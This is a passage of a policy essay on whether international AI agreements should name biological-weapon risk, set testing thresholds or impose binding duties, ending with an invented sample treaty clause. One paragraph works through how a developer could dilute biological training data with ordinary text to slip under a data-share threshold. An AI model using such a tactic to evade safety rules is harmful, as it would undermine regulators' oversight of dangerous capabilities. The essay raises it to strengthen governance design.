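Vice President Vance warned in Paris that rules could slow progress, although he was speaking about AI in general. Abiri (2025) argues instead in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that good rules often help industry by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. That comparison is of limited use for biology, because a more predictable market doesn't help a biologist who can't use a model.

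Some of the drawbacks are already visible. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets, a useful step in developing drugs. Axios reported that protein design was not generally available in the company's most capable model. A researcher looking for a new drug might reasonably see that as a loss.

Guerra proposes managed access, in which only approved scientists can use the most powerful tools and data. Researchers already use such arrangements for human genome data to protect privacy and security. The National Academies committee also advised governments to distinguish between what a tool can do and what a person intends, so that they don't restrict research unnecessarily. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, quotes the committee's co-chair, Michael Imperiale, on the need to balance the risk of misuse against research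 that protects people.

Managed access is harder to justify to poorer countries. A scientist at a famous university can easily prove who she is, while one at a small institute in a country without a biosecurity office may struggle. Open models don't require users to prove who they are. Özcan and colleagues cite a report in which GitHub, a website where programmers share code, found a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America and linked it indirectly to open AI tools.

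Nationality can also decide who gets access. An American policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology prohibits purely computational research only if it involves an "entity of concern", which can mean a country. A similar rule for AI models could exclude honest scientists because of their governments. In the biological weapons talks, delegations have long argued about refused export licences and the duty in Article X to share technology. Many would probably see restricted models as another refusal to share. Offering help with access is a reasonable reply only if the countries that control the models keep the promise.

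### Does the convention already cover it?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons no matter how someone makes them, so a new AI text may be unnecessary. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, explains that its general wording covers future science, but he doesn't conclude that a new text is unnecessary. The argument is a good reason not to ban the weapons again, because a second definition could give governments an excuse to dispute the original.

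The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't explicitly require AI models to be tested, so it doesn't make naming biological risk redundant in an agreement about testing them. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing arrangements need to adapt. An AI agreement can use the convention's definition of a biological weapon and add a duty for developers.

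### Thresholds that help attackers or go out of date

Publishing details about biological risk can be dangerous. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, institutions lack clear guidance on handling information that benefits the public but could also help someone cause harm. A very detailed threshold might show an attacker which problems experts consider hardest.

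The danger of publishing a threshold depends on what it contains. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a line such as "raises beginners' success at a harmless task by 10 percentage points", but would learn a lot from a list of the missing steps in a weapons project. Announcing that a particular model has crossed a threshold could also help attackers decide which model to try. But companies already make such announcements, and if they kept this secret, outsiders could not check whether they had added safeguards. A sensible compromise is to publish the threshold and keep the sensitive test questions private.

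Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as Liu Chong of the Chinese research institute CICIR has argued about AI red lines in general. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes a related point about biology, that "static lists are insufficient" once people can easily design new organisms, though it places that ability well beyond today's AI.

Thresholds based on computing power are already a poor guide to biological risk, and Peppin and colleagues add that developers can manipulate categories based on training data. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under a rule that covers models with more than 50% biological training data, a model with 60% would be covered. If the developer added ordinary text equal to a quarter of the original data, the biological share would drop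 to 48% and the rule would no longer apply, even though the model would still be trained on all the same biological data.

These objections apply much more to the details of a rule than to naming the hazard. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has avoided the problem for half a century by not listing specific agents.

### Does biology distract from present harms?

One objection to naming biological risk is that it could take officials' limited time away from the harm AI already does through fraud, discrimination and false information. Peppin and colleagues ask whether the evidence justifies the attention and resources that biological risk receives, but they don't claim that it crowds out other problems.

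Multiplying deaths by probabilities can justify almost any budget for preventing a large biological attack, because nobody knows how likely one is. COVID-19 has killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, so an attack ten times as deadly would kill about 70 million. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected toll would be 7,000 deaths a year. If it were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 70.

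A better reply is that some of the spending helps in either case. The National Academies committee recommends disease surveillance and faster vaccine development for both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Testing AI models for biological risk has fewer side benefits, so the objection is stronger there. Naming biological risk in one sentence of a declaration diverts very little from work on discrimination.

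### Which arguments bear on which choice

Officials rarely explain in public why they included or left out a phrase, so most of these arguments come from researchers and companies. In the table, "none known" means that no government negotiator is known to have made the argument publicly.

| Argument | Naming the risk | Setting a threshold | Making a duty binding | Negotiator on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
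| A named hazard can be tested | For | For | For | Partly, in the Seoul statement |
| States have already renounced the weapons | For | No bearing | Little bearing | Implied in the Seoul statement |
| Outbreaks cross borders | For | Little bearing | For | In general terms, at Bletchley |
| Safeguards weaken if one country acts alone | Little bearing | For a common one | For | None known |
| The evidence is limited | Weakly against | Against | Against | None known |
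| Materials are easier to control | No bearing | Weakly against | Against duties on AI developers | None known |
| Restrictions slow medicine | No bearing | Against a low one | Against | Vance, about AI in general |
| Restrictions widen the gap for poorer countries | No bearing | Little bearing | Against | Delegations in Geneva, about biology in general |
| The convention already covers it | Against | Little bearing | Against a second ban | None known |
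| Details could guide an attacker | No bearing | Against a detailed public one | No bearing | None known |
| Fixed rules go out of date | Little bearing | Against | Against fixing details in a treaty | Partly, a British delegate on scientific advice |
| It distracts from present harms | Weakly against | Against | Against | None known |

The only argument directly against naming biological risk is that the convention already covers it, and an AI agreement can answer this by referring to the convention. The arguments for and against binding duties are more evenly balanced. INHR suggests considering mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. A similar problem led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal that would require leading developers to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and answer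 to a government agency. The arguments against binding duties are the burden on science and the weakness of the evidence, and both depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

### A sample clause

A treaty could separate the lasting part of a rule from the part that needs frequent changes. The following clause is invented, but November's US screening policy makes a similar division by leaving NIST to set technical standards for DNA suppliers.

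> 1. The Parties recognise that AI models, including models trained on biological data, could help individuals, groups or governments to develop, produce, acquire or use weapons that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits.
>
> 2. Each Party shall require developers in its jurisdiction to test a model for this hazard before release if the Technical Annex lists its class. If a model reaches a threshold in the Annex, or if testing cannot rule this out, the developer shall apply the safeguards that the Annex specifies.
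>
> 3. A Technical Committee shall review the Annex at least once a year and may amend it by a two-thirds vote.
>
> 4. The Committee shall publish its thresholds. It may withhold test questions, and any results that would help someone misuse a model.
>
> 5. The Parties shall ensure that qualified researchers of any nationality can use restricted models for peaceful purposes, and shall help researchers in developing countries to qualify.

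The clause addresses the objection about outdated rules better than it addresses the others. Paragraph 1 describes a purpose and could remain unchanged for decades, while the committee could change a threshold within a year without a new treaty. The annex could also list particular kinds of biological design tool, which a rule about the largest general-purpose models would not cover.

Referring to the convention avoids a second definition of a biological weapon. Including governments corrects an omission by the Seoul ministers, who mentioned only non-state actors. Paragraph 2 also specifies what developers should do when a test is inconclusive, a decision that the EU code leaves largely to each company.

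Paragraph 4 limits the information available to attackers, but it also makes the committee harder to check, because outsiders who can't see a result have to trust the people who can.

The clause only partly answers the objection about evidence. The committee could start with testing alone and add thresholds later, as in the National Academies' if-then strategy. A sceptic could still object to the cost of the tests, especially at a university that has built a small protein tool. INHR recommends financial or other incentives for academic laboratories, and the annex could assign them cheaper tests.

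Paragraph 5 addresses the concerns of scientists and poorer countries, but a government could define "qualified" so narrowly that few foreigners met the standard. The clause doesn't cover synthetic DNA, so anyone who thinks materials matter more would want a companion article. It also can't stop a developer in a country outside the treaty from publishing a dangerous model, and it doesn't address the objection that governments should spend their time on other harms.

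Governments would probably object most to the voting rule. A two-thirds vote would stop a single delegation from blocking an update, as one can in the biological weapons talks, but a country that lost the vote would still have to change its rules for its own companies. Allowing countries to opt out would make the clause easier to accept, but a developer could then release its model from a country that had opted out.

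Negotiators who can't accept that could adopt paragraph 1 by itself. It would be more explicit about biological weapons than either summit declaration that the United States and China have both endorsed, though it would set no threshold and create no duty.
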